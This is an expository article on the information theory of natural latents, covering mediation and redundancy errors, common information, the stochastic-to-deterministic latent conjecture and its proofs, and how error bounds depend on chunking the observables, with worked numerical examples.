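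Defenders of the theory can reply that these examples all use a mediator that contains everything, and that a researcher should look for a small one. Suppose ten directions in a layer mediated between one thousand words and the next thousand, and she measured them only to limited precision (a single number with unlimited digits could encode the entire text). Ten coarse measurements cannot hold a thousand words, so they would have to contain mainly what the two passages share. Limiting the mediator's size in this way makes the theorem informative, but it doesn't make the latent easy to read. She would need a separate condition for that, such as requiring a simple formula to recover the latent from the activations.

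### Concepts that no small part reveals

Redundancy requires every observable to reveal the latent, and many everyday concepts fail this requirement when the observables are small. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a September 2025 post, gives the example of a dog, which is not redundant over its atoms because no single atom reveals that it belongs to a dog. The atoms provide that information only jointly, like the two units that record a bit by agreeing or disagreeing. The same is true of single pixels in a photograph and most single words in a text.

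Wentworth and Lorell have two kinds of answer. One is to weaken the redundancy condition. An early version of the theory required only that leaving out any single observable lose little information about the latent. They consider this too weak for everyday concepts, because a dog is still recognisable with far more than one atom missing. An intermediate condition might require that most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the atoms be enough to recognise the dog.

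The obvious version of that condition fails for codes such as Shamir's secret sharing, in which any k shares reveal a secret completely and any k − 1 reveal nothing. Large enough samples of shares all reveal the secret, but the secret doesn't mediate between the shares, because someone who knows it and k − 1 of them can work out all the others. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* adds that no fixed sample size works for a dog, because a compact sample that includes a strand of DNA needs far fewer atoms than one scattered over the whole body.

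The other answer is to choose different variables. The post proposes larger features, such as the shape of the skull, the DNA and the sound of the bark. Each reveals what kind of animal it is, and the features are independent once that kind is known. This works only if we already know that the object is an ordinary animal, since a statue can also have a dog's head.

Researchers still have to find the features. The post's basic algorithm computes a variable for every subset of the original parts, and a hundred parts have more than 10³⁰ subsets. The post acknowledges that this is intractable and that a practical version would need a way to guess which groups to try. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* links that guesswork to the wider problem of assembling suitable datasets. For a layer with thousands of units, choosing the groups could easily be harder than testing the conditions.

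Translation between models requires less than the objection suggests, because the proof of the central theorem needs only two observables. It is enough that two separate groups of atoms, such as the dog's front half and its back half, each reveal the dog, and that Bob's latent mediates between those groups. Chunking is one way to form such groups.

The groups have to be separate, because the guarantee can fail if they overlap. Readers of the post suggested defining redundancy over whichever groups of parts reveal the concept, and one thought that the groups could partially overlap. For a counterexample, let X₁ and X₃ be copies of the same random bit, let X₂ be another, independent random bit, and let R be whether the two bits match. X₁ and X₂ together determine R, and so do X₃ and X₂. All three observables are independent given the copied bit, so it mediates, but it leaves a full bit of uncertainty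 about R. The guarantee fails because both groups contain X₂, which supplies information about R that the mediator doesn't contain.

### Too many latents

Even with suitable variables, a dataset seems to contain far more natural latents than a network can learn. A set of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets, and the members of any subset may have something in common besides being dogs, such as being grey and having three legs. The theorems don't predict which of these latents a network will learn.

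Many of these latents don't exist. Mediation and redundancy are conditions on probabilities, so a coincidence in one sample doesn't satisfy them. If three unrelated dogs all happen to be grey, learning the colour of one would not have helped predict the others', so there is no dependence for a latent to explain.

The remaining groups are those whose members provide information about each other, such as breeds, litters and photographs taken with the same camera. There are still many of these, and each new choice of observables can bring a new latent. For instance, fir trees have more in common with each other than trees in general do.

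The people who developed the theory suggest that latents natural over larger parts of the world are more likely to matter. For example, the common features of cats are spread over all the world's cats, whereas one cat's genome is confined to that cat's cells. They allow that particular circumstances can override this, such as when someone lives with the cat. One critic objected that what cats have in common worldwide is not what matters most about them, since a mouse mainly needs to know how to avoid being eaten.

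Training favours some latents over others, even though a network has no needs of this kind. A latent that improves a language model's predictions in millions of documents reduces its average error more than one that helps equally per document but in only three. Frequency in the training data therefore takes the place of extent in the world, although a network may still not learn a common latent if it is hard to compute. This is a reason to choose observables that often occur together for a first test, such as consecutive passages of the same document, rather than a pair of documents that only a specialist would think to compare.

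## Establishing that a natural latent exists

A researcher who has chosen X₁ and X₂ still has to find out whether they have a natural latent. Almost no pair of variables has one that meets the conditions exactly, and neither does the pair made up of a text's beginning and a language model's continuation of it. So she has to ask how small the errors can be. She also needs to know whether the existence of a latent that passes the looser stochastic test guarantees that another passes the deterministic test. Mathematicians working on the theory announced in 2025 that they had solved this problem, then reopened it, then solved it again in 2026.

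### Why exact natural latents are rare

An exact natural latent is a function of each observable, so f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Unless the latent is constant, this deterministic constraint means that some values of X₁ never occur with some values of X₂. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an August 2025 post, describes the possible pairs as forming blocks. Each value of X₁ and each value of X₂ belongs to only one block, and within a block the two observables are independent. For example, suppose two people each draw a card, with replacement, from a pack that is either all red or all black. The colour of the pack is an exact natural latent, because each card reveals it and the draws are independent given the colour.

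The bag of dice has no such constraint. A fair die can land on six five times in a row, so any batch of five rolls can occur alongside any other. Only a constant function always gives the same value on both batches, and a constant doesn't account for their dependence. The type of die is therefore an approximate natural latent, with an error of 0.0009 bits, and cannot be an exact one.

Allowing the latent to be random doesn't help. For an exact stochastic natural latent, the latent's distribution given X₁ must equal its distribution given X₂ for every pair of values that can occur together. This distribution is therefore the same throughout each block, so the latent contains the block label, or part of it, plus noise.

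Language models normally compute next-token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. Any continuation can therefore follow any beginning, so the two have no exact natural latent unless the beginning has no influence on the continuation. Text-generation software often discards the least likely tokens, which makes some continuations impossible, but the resulting constraints depend on where someone set the cutoff. For this choice of observables, critics could claim that the exact conditions fail, rather than only that nobody has shown they hold. The theory can apply here only in its approximate form.

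### Two kinds of common information

Two variables can share information even when no variable consists of exactly the shared bits. Information theorists have two older ways to represent the shared information as a variable, and a series of online posts in June and July 2026 connected both to natural latents.

Peter Gács and János Körner proposed the first in 1973. Alice sees only X₁ and Bob sees only X₂. Without communicating, each computes a value, and the two values must always match. The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the most informative variable W that they can compute in this way:

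K(X₁; X₂) = max H(W), where W = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For variables with finitely many values, we can find W by drawing a point for each value of X₁ and each value of X₂, then connecting two points if the pair can occur. Alice's and Bob's functions must agree along every connection, so W can only be the label of a connected group of points. The probabilities of the connections don't affect the grouping, so a single extremely rare pair can join two groups and destroy the common variable.

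Aaron Wyner took the opposite approach in 1975 and asked for the least information that fully explains the dependence:

C(X₁; X₂) = min I(X₁, X₂; Λ), where I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0

In the language of natural latents, this is the information in the smallest exact mediator. The Gács–Körner variable is the largest exactly redundant one.

The three quantities always satisfy K ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ C. The first inequality holds because anything Alice and Bob can both compute is part of the information their observations share. The second holds because the mediator must contain all of that shared information.

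An exact natural latent exists only if K, I(X₁; X₂) and C are equal. The latent's entropy is at most K because it is redundant, and at least C because it mediates, so C ≤ K. Since K ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ C always holds, all three must be equal. Conversely, conditioning on the Gács–Körner variable leaves I(X₁; X₂) − K bits of mutual information between X₁ and X₂. If that difference is zero, the variable mediates and is therefore a natural latent.

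When a reader of the 2026 posts asked what Alice and Bob might be observing, the reply described two cameras pointed at an elephant from opposite sides. The pictures share a lot of information, but many pictures of the back are compatible with any one picture of the front, so in practice nothing informative computed from one picture is certain to match something computed from the other. Fully explaining the dependence between the pictures might require the elephant's exact position, including details that neither camera captures.

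### Two bits that disagree 1 percent of the time

Let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits that disagree with probability 0.01. All four combinations can occur, so the Gács–Körner common information is zero. The mutual information is 1 − h(0.01), or about 0.92 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability p.

Wyner's mediator for this case is a third fair bit, Λ. Each observable copies Λ but flips it with a small probability a, independently of the other. The observables disagree when exactly one copy is flipped, so 2a(1 − a) must equal q, which gives a = ½(1 − √(1 − 2q)). Wyner proved that no exact mediator contains less information, so

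C = 1 + h(q) − 2h(a)

For q = 0.01, a is about 0.005 and C is about 0.99 bits. The table compares the three quantities, in bits, for other rates of disagreement.

| Rate of disagreement | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A rare disagreement removes all the exactly computable common information and hardly affects the mutual information. (A related sensitivity to rare events produces the "tiny mixtures" counterexample, which concerns models whose predictions differ slightly.)

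The bits have a good approximate natural latent even though K is zero. X₁ mediates exactly, and X₂ determines it with an error of h(0.01), or 0.081 bits. By the central theorem, any exact mediator in Bob's model leaves at most 0.081 bits of uncertainty about X₁. That would be an excellent translation for most purposes.

### The trade-off between the two errors

The 2026 posts derive an equation that connects the errors of any latent over any pair of observables, using the stochastic form of redundancy:

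I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(X₁, X₂; Λ) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. The right side is the mediation error plus the amount by which the latent's information about the observables exceeds the information the observables share with each other. The equation follows from expanding the mutual information in different orders, and it holds for any distribution.

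If the mediation error is zero, the redundancy errors must add up to at least C − I(X₁; X₂), where C is Wyner's common information. For the two bits that disagree 1 percent of the time, this minimum is 0.070 bits, and Wyner's mediator reaches it with an error of 0.035 bits for each observable. If the redundancy errors must be zero instead, the latent can only be a constant, and the mediation error is 0.92 bits.

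No general formula gives the lowest redundancy error for each level of mediation error between these extremes, but the posts give one for a pair of Gaussian variables with a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. Such a pair has no exact common variable. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that an exact common variable can exist only if some feature of X₁ correlates perfectly with some feature of X₂, and no feature of one Gaussian variable has a correlation above ρ with a feature of the other.

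The best latent for this pair is itself Gaussian. It explains part of the correlation and leaves a smaller correlation r between the observables once its value is known. Its errors are

ε_med = ½ log₂(1 / (1 − r²))

ε_red = ½ log₂((1 + ρ) / (1 + r))

where ε_red is the error for each observable separately. The proof that no other latent, Gaussian or otherwise, does better uses Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar's solution to a relaxed version of Wyner's problem, which allows some dependence to remain. For ρ = 0.8, the observables share 0.74 bits, and the formulas give the following errors in bits.

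| Remaining correlation r | Mediation error | Redundancy error for each observable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0 |

Leaving 0.05 bits of dependence unexplained reduces the redundancy error by about 40 percent, but no latent over this pair can have all three errors below 0.16 bits.

As ρ approaches 1, the redundancy error of an exact mediator rises towards half a bit, and the lowest balanced error rises towards 0.21 bits. At ρ = 1, both drop to zero because the observables are identical and either can serve as the latent.

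The same half bit appears with a coin or die of unknown bias. The bias mediates exactly between two long runs of equal length. Someone who has seen one run and then sees the other has twice as much data, which halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. Halving the variance of a bell curve provides half a bit of information, however much data she started with. This is why more flips of Carol's coin don't drive the errors to zero.

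The posts conclude from these formulas that two observers with different views never have exactly the same concept, and that an AI system's version of any concept will differ somewhat from ours. They also describe near-perfect agreement as the case where a fully shared concept has the largest error. The calculation for two bits doesn't support that as a general rule. When the rate of disagreement falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, the redundancy error of Wyner's mediator falls from 0.17 bits to 0.035 and then to 0.005. The half-bit floor comes from quantities that vary continuously. A concept with a few well-separated values, such as whether there is an elephant in the room, need not have it, and the posts suggest that this may be part of why minds use discrete symbols.

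Errors can add up across the many features in a network's representation. Suppose two groups of activations contained a thousand independent pairs of Gaussian features, each pair with a correlation of 0.8. An exact mediator would have a redundancy error of about 424 bits for each group, compared with the 737 bits the groups would share.

The introduction to the posts announces a result about how to divide a limited error among features with different correlations. The best latent reduces every strong correlation to the same remaining level and leaves out any feature whose correlation is already below that level. This fits the formulas above, because the rate at which one error trades against the other depends only on the remaining correlation. For example, with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and a common level of 0.3, the latent would contain information about only the first two features.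 As correlations weakened with distance, features would disappear from the shared latent one at a time instead of all gradually becoming vaguer. The author suggests testing this on learned representations. But real activations need not be Gaussian, and a nonlinear relation between them could contain a discrete latent that these formulas miss.

One reader pointed to an existing method, correlation explanation, which searches for latents with low mediation error. Mediation is only one of the two conditions, so a researcher using this method would still have to check whether each observable reveals the latent.

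### From stochastic latents to deterministic ones

The trade-off formulas allow random latents, but Alice's full guarantee needs a deterministic one. A reader of the August 2025 post illustrated the difference with a foggy mirror and goose pimples. Suppose both depend on the temperature but are otherwise unconnected, and either one tells you about as much about the temperature as both together. The temperature is then an approximate stochastic natural latent, although seeing a foggy mirror doesn't reveal the exact temperature. The corresponding deterministic latent is roughly whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. Another reader added that the example works only if the mirror fogs at about the same temperatures that give people goose pimples.

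In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with some error, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. They considered two or three times the original error acceptable and were unsure about much larger multiples.

According to the August 2025 post, stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in data, because one only has to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. If the conjecture were proved, finding such a triple would also establish that a deterministic latent exists.

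One example from the discussion of the bounty shows why the right function can be hard to guess. Two observables each report a hidden fair bit, and each is wrong a tenth of the time, often together. The hidden bit's largest stochastic error is about 0.09 bits. Copying either observable gives a deterministic latent with a largest error of about 0.47 bits, more than five times as much. But the function that indicates whether both observables equal 1 has a largest error of only 0.24 bits. The size of the gap also depends on how one combines the errors. If one adds the three errors instead of taking the largest, the total is 0.47 bits for copying an observable and 0.27 for the hidden bit, a ratio of 1.7.

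### The failed proof of August 2025

On 21 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, published a theorem about resampling. Start with a latent Λ whose two redundancy errors are at most ε in KL divergence. Discard its value and draw a new one, Λ′, from P[Λ | X₂]. Since the draw uses only X₂, one redundancy condition then holds exactly. They claimed that the other holds to within 9ε and gave an argument in three steps:

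1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and otherwise takes a fixed blank value. Every error shrinks by the factor p, so it seems enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
2. For tiny errors, approximate the KL divergence (in nats) by twice the squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
3. Connect the two distributions of interest by three straight segments, each with an average length of at most √(ε/2). The total length is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling it gives 9ε.

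The next day's post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, used the theorem to settle the conjecture, and Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty. The proof resamples the latent, then improves it until no error can fall without another rising. Any two latent values compatible with the same value of X₂ then give the same predictions for X₁, so one can merge them. Merging all such values makes the latent a function of X₂.

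In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the second step of the resampling proof was invalid. The approximation is accurate only when the ratio between the two probabilities is close to 1, and the first step makes both smaller without changing their ratio. For example, if an outcome has a probability of 0.1 under one distribution and 0.001 under the other, the KL divergence is about 2.2 times the approximation, both before and after the first step divides the probabilities by a million.

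They also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, with an error more than ten times ε, and further work with Lorell's help showed that the ratio of the error to ε can grow without limit. Their examples involve extreme probabilities, but a small system with two alarms fails in the same way. Both alarms sound with probability b, only the second sounds with probability b, and otherwise both stay silent. Let Λ be whether the first alarm sounds. Λ mediates exactly, and X₁ determines it. When the second alarm sounds, 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ remains given X₂, so the only error is 2b bits.

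Now redraw the latent from X₂, which means tossing a coin whenever the second alarm sounds. Sometimes the first alarm is silent and the new latent still says that it sounded. Someone who saw only X₁ would have considered this almost impossible, and KL divergence charges heavily for such surprises. The new error is about b(½ log₂(1/b) + 0.22) bits. If b is one in a trillion, that is ten times the original error, and the ratio keeps growing as b shrinks. (Giving the impossible combinations a sufficiently tiny probability, as the theorem requires, doesn't change this.)

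The example refutes the resampling theorem but does not refute the conjecture, because the first alarm was already a deterministic latent with an error of 2b before resampling. Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless thought, while investigating the discovery, that it was more than 80 percent likely to be a fundamental and fatal flaw for a large part of their theory.

### What changing the measure of error achieved

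On 31 October 2025, Lorell, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a resampling theorem with a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(U ‖ V) = ½ D(U ‖ W) + ½ D(V ‖ W), where W = ½(U + V)

Because W includes half of each distribution, an outcome that is common under one and nearly impossible under the other can add only a limited amount to the divergence. The divergence never exceeds 1 bit, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality. In the alarm example, the Jensen–Shannon error is about 0.62b bits before resampling and 0.56b after, however small b is.

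Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the errors of the conditions that X₁ alone, or X₂ alone, contains all the information about Λ, and let ε_med be the mediation error, all measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. If one redraws the latent from P[Λ | X₁], the first redundancy error becomes zero and the other two errors are at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² for redundancy

(2√ε₁ + √ε_med)² for mediation

The bounds come from adding distances along a path, as in the third step of the failed proof, but here the distance is valid at every scale. Both bounds are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med). When each of the three errors is 0.001 bits, the detailed formulas give 0.009 bits and this simpler bound gives 0.015. The simpler bound is uninformative once the errors total 0.2 bits, because the divergence can never exceed 1 bit.

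This theorem doesn't provide a deterministic latent, because the redrawn variable is generally still random. For example, if Λ included an irrelevant coin toss, the new latent includes a fresh one that no observable reveals. The theorem also doesn't imply anything comparable under KL divergence, as the alarms example shows, so its errors can't be used directly in the central theorem's bound.

Lorell wrote that he and Wentworth were not sure whether to switch measures throughout the theory. One commenter defended KL divergence, arguing that minds should prefer models that compress and predict efficiently, and that KL divergence measures this. On that view, the Jensen–Shannon result is mathematically convenient, but the original reason for caring about the errors no longer applies.

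### The state of the problem in 2026

By January 2026 the conjecture looked true, but nobody could prove it. Gillen and Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, compared the summed three errors of the best stochastic and deterministic latents for many small distributions. The largest ratio they found between the two sums was about 1.82 for pairs of binary variables. A long search over variables with three values gave about 1.79, apart from a few larger results caused by optimiser failures. They came close to a proof for two fair bits, showing that no small change improves their stochastic latent, but they did not rule out a better one that differs more.

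They also identified three deterministic latents that exist for every pair of variables. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X₁; X₂). Copies of X₁ and X₂ mediate exactly and have redundancy errors of H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁), respectively. Every pair therefore has an approximate natural latent if one tolerates enough error, and a claim to have found one in a network means little unless the latent's errors are well below the nonzero errors of the constant and the copies.

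Gillen and Harwood hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that no stochastic latent could be much better than the best of these three. A commenter showed that this can't work in general, using two strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but the constant and both copies have errors of k bits.

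On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, which he had spent about a month using large language models to write in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. He proved that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function of the observables whose deterministic errors add up to at most 1,771 times the summed stochastic errors of any latent, with all errors measured by KL divergence. The same function satisfies this bound for every latent.

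A machine-checked proof can prove the wrong statement if the conjecture was formalised incorrectly. One reader had independently formalised the same conjecture without AI assistance, and adapted Lorell's proof to that version with a little extra code. This is good evidence that the theorem is the intended one, though Lorell didn't write a prose proof and few people are likely to have followed the argument.

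The August 2025 announcement and the bounty both carry later notes withdrawing the first proof, and the announcement now also links to the new one. When Wentworth and Lorell introduced their September 2025 paper online, they wrote that the first proof let them use deterministic latents without losing generality. They later added that the proof had a fatal flaw, but the paper's theorems don't depend on it. As of August 2026, the existence problem is solved up to the size of the constant, but the KL divergence version of the resampling theorem is false.

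Contributors soon reduced the constant from 1,771 to 698 and then to 96. Another contributor reported a formal proof that the constant must be at least about 1.95, slightly above the largest ratios from the earlier numerical searches. A Lean proof also covers any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

The theorem concerns the sum of the errors, and a stronger version that keeps the mediation error fixed is false. A counterexample uses the two bits that disagree 1 percent of the time and a latent that reveals X₁ with probability 0.1 and is otherwise blank. This latent has a mediation error of 0.83 bits and redundancy errors that add up to 0.008 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.92 bits, so the stronger version would exclude it. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.081 bits, ten times those of the stochastic latent,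 and this ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent is made blank more often. Turning a stochastic latent into a deterministic one may therefore require a higher mediation error.

For a network, even a constant factor of 96 is large. If the beginning and continuation of a text share 40 bits, a constant latent already achieves a total error of 40 bits. The theorem improves on that only if a stochastic latent's errors add up to less than 0.42 bits. If the true factor is near 2, a total below 20 bits would be enough. The proof also gives no practical way to construct the function, so a researcher who finds a good enough stochastic latent in a network will know that a deterministic one exists but will still have to look for it.

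## Following the errors as the number of variables grows

A trained network has thousands of activations and even a short text has hundreds of words, but nearly all the error calculations so far involve two observables. Wentworth and Lorell note that their error bound "scales with the number n of observables". If the actual error also grows this way, a tiny error per variable could make the theorem useless for anything the size of a network. If only the bound grows, a better proof or a better choice of variables could fix the problem. Which case applies depends on the version of the redundancy condition.

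### Where n enters the proofs

The 2023 theorem for many variables uses a weak redundancy condition, under which leaving out any one observable loses little information about R. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, an online post, restates the theorem using mutual information, which makes it easier to see where n comes in. The proof considers one observable at a time and then adds up the results. If X₋ⱼ stands for all the observables except Xⱼ, the bound is

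I(R; X | M) ≤ Σⱼ [ I(Xⱼ; X₋ⱼ | M) + I(R; Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ) ]

The left side is what R reveals about the data beyond what M already does. In each bracket, the first term is a mediation error and the second is a redundancy error. (As in the two-variable version, R and M must have no connection except through the observables.)

The proofs by diagram get their sum from what Wentworth and Lorell call the Frankenstein Rule. Under this rule, a new diagram can take the arrows into each variable from any one of several existing diagrams, and its error is at most the sum of theirs. The proof needs only one error term per variable but adds all the others, which is valid because they can't be negative. With one diagram per observable, this can overstate the error considerably. Wentworth and Lorell mention in a March 2025 draft that tracking each variable's error separately gives a tighter bound.

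Under the weak condition, however, no proof could remove the factor of n entirely. Suppose the observables are 1,000 independent fair coin flips, and R is a copy of the list that shows each flip with probability 0.01 and leaves it blank otherwise. Leaving out one flip loses 0.01 bits of information about R. A constant mediates exactly, since the flips are independent. But R contains 10 bits of information about the flips and a constant contains none, so the error is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 bits.

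The sum doesn't always grow, because the individual errors may shrink as n increases. If the 1,000 flips come from one coin of unknown bias, any one flip adds only about 0.0007 bits of information about the bias to what the other 999 provide, so the 1,000 redundancy errors add up to about 0.7 bits. With 10,000 flips, each error is about a tenth as large and the total is about the same.

The 2025 paper requires each observable alone to determine R, which makes the factor of n unnecessary. Attaching a copy of R to every observable would add n redundancy errors, but two copies are enough for the proof, so a researcher can pick the two observables that reveal R best and ignore the rest. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* also proves this newer version, using two separate groups of observables and no sum over n.

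The resampling construction avoids a growing sum in a similar way. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a June 2024 post, redraws every observable once from its distribution given all the others and uses the list of redrawn values, X′, as a latent. If some latent has mediation error ε_med and redundancy error ε_red, and each observable alone reveals nearly everything about that latent, then the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. The mediation error of X′ is no larger than its redundancy error. The proof is for three observables, and one step combines a diagram for each of them. For longer lists, the post recommends first grouping the observables into two or three chunks.

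This theorem is mainly useful for ruling latents out. In the post's test on 24 noisy readings of one Gaussian quantity, X′ has a redundancy error of 2.13 bits, so any latent that mediates exactly between the readings must have a redundancy error of at least 2.13/7, or 0.30 bits. The quantity itself has an error of 2.14 bits, so the theorem doesn't settle whether another latent could have as little as a seventh of that error.

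### When a bound is vacuous

Learning M cannot increase the average uncertainty about R, so H(R | M) is never more than H(R). A bound larger than H(R) is vacuous, because it would hold even if M had nothing to do with R.

Suppose R is a fair bit and the observables are 1,000 copies of it, each flipped independently with probability 0.01. One copy leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about R. Adding the errors for all the copies gives a bound of 81 bits, although R has only one bit of entropy. But if M mediates exactly, any two copies give a bound of 0.16 bits. Two chunks of five copies each give a bound of 0.00016 bits, and two chunks of 500 each give a bound below 10⁻³⁴⁹ bits. The true error is below the smallest of these bounds, so the growth to 81 bits comes entirely from adding the errors.

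The sum can still be useful for a different purpose. Daniel C, in *Daniel C's Shortform*, points out that

Σᵢ H(R | Xᵢ) = nH(R) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; R)

and suggests searching for natural latents by maximising the last term among candidates with the same entropy. For the noisy copies, the right side is 1,000 − 919 = 81 bits. This works as a score for comparing candidates, because all of them have the same n, but its absolute size says little about how well any of them would translate.

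The 24 Gaussian readings show how much the bound depends on the redundancy condition. Each reading is the hidden quantity plus independent noise with half the hidden quantity's standard deviation. Together the readings provide 3.30 bits of information about the hidden quantity, so any bound above 3.30 bits is vacuous. The post reports the errors for one reading and for all but one, and the formula for Gaussian variables gives the error for halves. The hidden quantity mediates exactly, so the bounds in the table, given in bits, contain only redundancy errors.

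| What must reveal the latent | Error of each condition | Conditions added | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading alone | 2.14 | 24 | 51.3 |
| Two chosen readings, each alone | 2.14 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Each half of the readings | 0.49 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Any 23 of the 24 readings | 0.030 | 24 | 0.73 |

If M is the hidden quantity and R is a value redrawn from M's distribution given the readings, the true error is 0.50 bits. Splitting the readings into halves gives a far better bound than using them one at a time, but a slightly worse one than leaving out one at a time.

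This partly contradicts Wentworth and Lorell's illustration. They observe that any 999 rolls of a biased die give about the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, but say that the resulting bound is poor and expect two chunks of 500 to give a much better one. By the formula above, the two chunks would give a slightly worse bound, for the same reason as with the Gaussian readings. But a single roll reveals very little about the bias, so the 2025 paper's redundancy condition holds only if the rolls are chunked.

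Chunking also can't fix a badly chosen latent. In the 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell warn against using the exact average of the rolls in place of an estimate of the bias. Anyone who knows the average and all but one of the rolls can work out the last roll, so the average creates a dependence between rolls that are otherwise independent given the bias. For 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, split into halves, the exact total has a mediation error of 4.6 bits and redundancy errors of 5.6 bits each under a normal approximation, while its entropy is only 10 bits. The same problem could affect a researcher who averages a feature of a network over every position in a text and tests the result as a latent at full precision. Rounding the average or adding noise to it removes the final digits that cause the problem.

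### Which dependencies a split cuts

Chunking has its largest effect on mediation errors. Suppose a latent explains most of the dependence among 1,024 variables, but the variables form 512 pairs, and the two members of each pair share another 0.01 bits that the latent does not account for. The total mediation error is 5.12 bits. (The sum over single observables would give 10.24, since it counts each pair once for each member.)

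The variables can be split into two chunks of 512. The mediation error between the chunks is zero if both members of every pair are in the same chunk, and 5.12 bits if every pair is separated. A random split separates about half the pairs, for an error of about 2.56 bits. Chunking can therefore remove all of the error or none of it, even though the variables and the latent stay the same.

Whether these 5.12 bits could cause an actual failure of translation depends on what the two members of each pair share. Suppose both record the same rare event, which happens about once in 1,200 cases and so has an entropy of 0.01 bits. If the split separates every pair, all 512 events can be determined from either chunk. The full list of events is then redundant, but the latent contains none of it, so the true error is 5.12 bits. If the members of each pair are instead only noisily correlated, with every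 combination of values possible, there is no exactly redundant variable for the latent to miss, and the error does not grow with the bound.

To find the best split, a researcher has to know which variables have leftover dependence on each other. She could estimate it for each of the 523,776 possible pairs, but this would miss dependencies that appear only in groups of three or more. The split that makes the mediation error zero does so by putting dependent variables in the same chunk, where the theorem no longer applies to their dependence.

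A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post raised this issue with an example. Three boxes contain big and small doughnuts in the same ratio. Boxes 1 and 2 also have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate, but box 3 has a different one. The question is whether the extra similarity between boxes 1 and 2 rules out a natural latent. Suppose someone takes many doughnuts from each box without knowing any of the ratios beforehand. If she groups boxes 1 and 2 and compares them with box 3, the ratio of sizes is an approximate natural latent. If she groups boxes 2 and 3 and compares them with box 1, the latent also includes the ratio of flavours. Both results are correct, but each concerns only what its own two chunks share. A network that passed a test based on the first grouping might therefore not represent flavour.

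One reply suggested treating size and flavour as separate variables, but conceded that almost any set of objects can be decomposed in a similar way. An algorithm given 200 examples each of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers should report that they have no common abstraction, but it would probably find one if it had enough freedom to choose variables and chunks.

Using several splits covers more of the dependencies. If each of the 1,024 variables has a different ten-digit binary label, a researcher can split them by the first digit, then by the second, and so on. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so the ten splits separate every pair at least once. But each leftover dependence then also crosses at least one split, so the ten mediation errors add up to at least 5.12 bits, however the labels are assigned.

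### Images, text and layers

A commenter on the 2023 post expected the causal structure of the world to supply the chunks, each occupying a small region of space and time. Sensors also have particular locations, so an observer's data already come partly divided in this way. This is plausible when most of the leftover dependence is between neighbours. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about two million pairs of adjacent pixels. If each pair shared 0.01 bits beyond the latent, and these amounts added up, the total would be about 20,000 bits. A cut down the middle crosses only 1,000 of the pairs, so the two halves would share only about 10 bits beyond the latent. Leaving out a strip around the cut would reduce the error further.

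How much a gap helps depends on how quickly dependence fades with distance. For example, each word in one 1,000-word passage might share a little information with each word in another, beyond what the latent explains. If the amount shared halves with every ten words of distance, leaving out 100 words between the passages removes 99.9 percent of the total. If it instead falls as the inverse square of the distance, the same gap removes only about 78 percent. Many dependencies in text span far more than 100 words. A character's name may appear in the first chapter and again in the last, and an essay's conclusion refers back to its introduction.

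Other ways of splitting a text don't solve this. If X₁ contains the odd-numbered sentences and X₂ the even-numbered ones, each chunk reveals nearly the whole plot, but almost every pronoun and every step of an argument links one chunk to the other. A latent would have to contain most of the story to mediate between them. If X₁ and X₂ are two distant passages, the latent could be much smaller, but a positive result would cover only what persists from one to the other, such as the language, the topic and the main characters.

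Within a layer of a network, there may be no useful notion of distance. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so the order of the units is arbitrary and gives no reason to divide them in one place rather than another. Units in a convolutional image network do have positions, but in the deeper layers each one responds to a large region of the image, and these regions overlap. Two groups of units on opposite sides of a layer may therefore depend on many of the same pixels. In a transformer, the activations at a later word can include information copied directly from earlier words, which adds to the dependence already present in the text. A reader asked under *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* how to find natural latents in Llama, a family of language models. The reply was to find a candidate by any method and check the conditions "over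 some choice of variables", which leaves that choice to the researcher.

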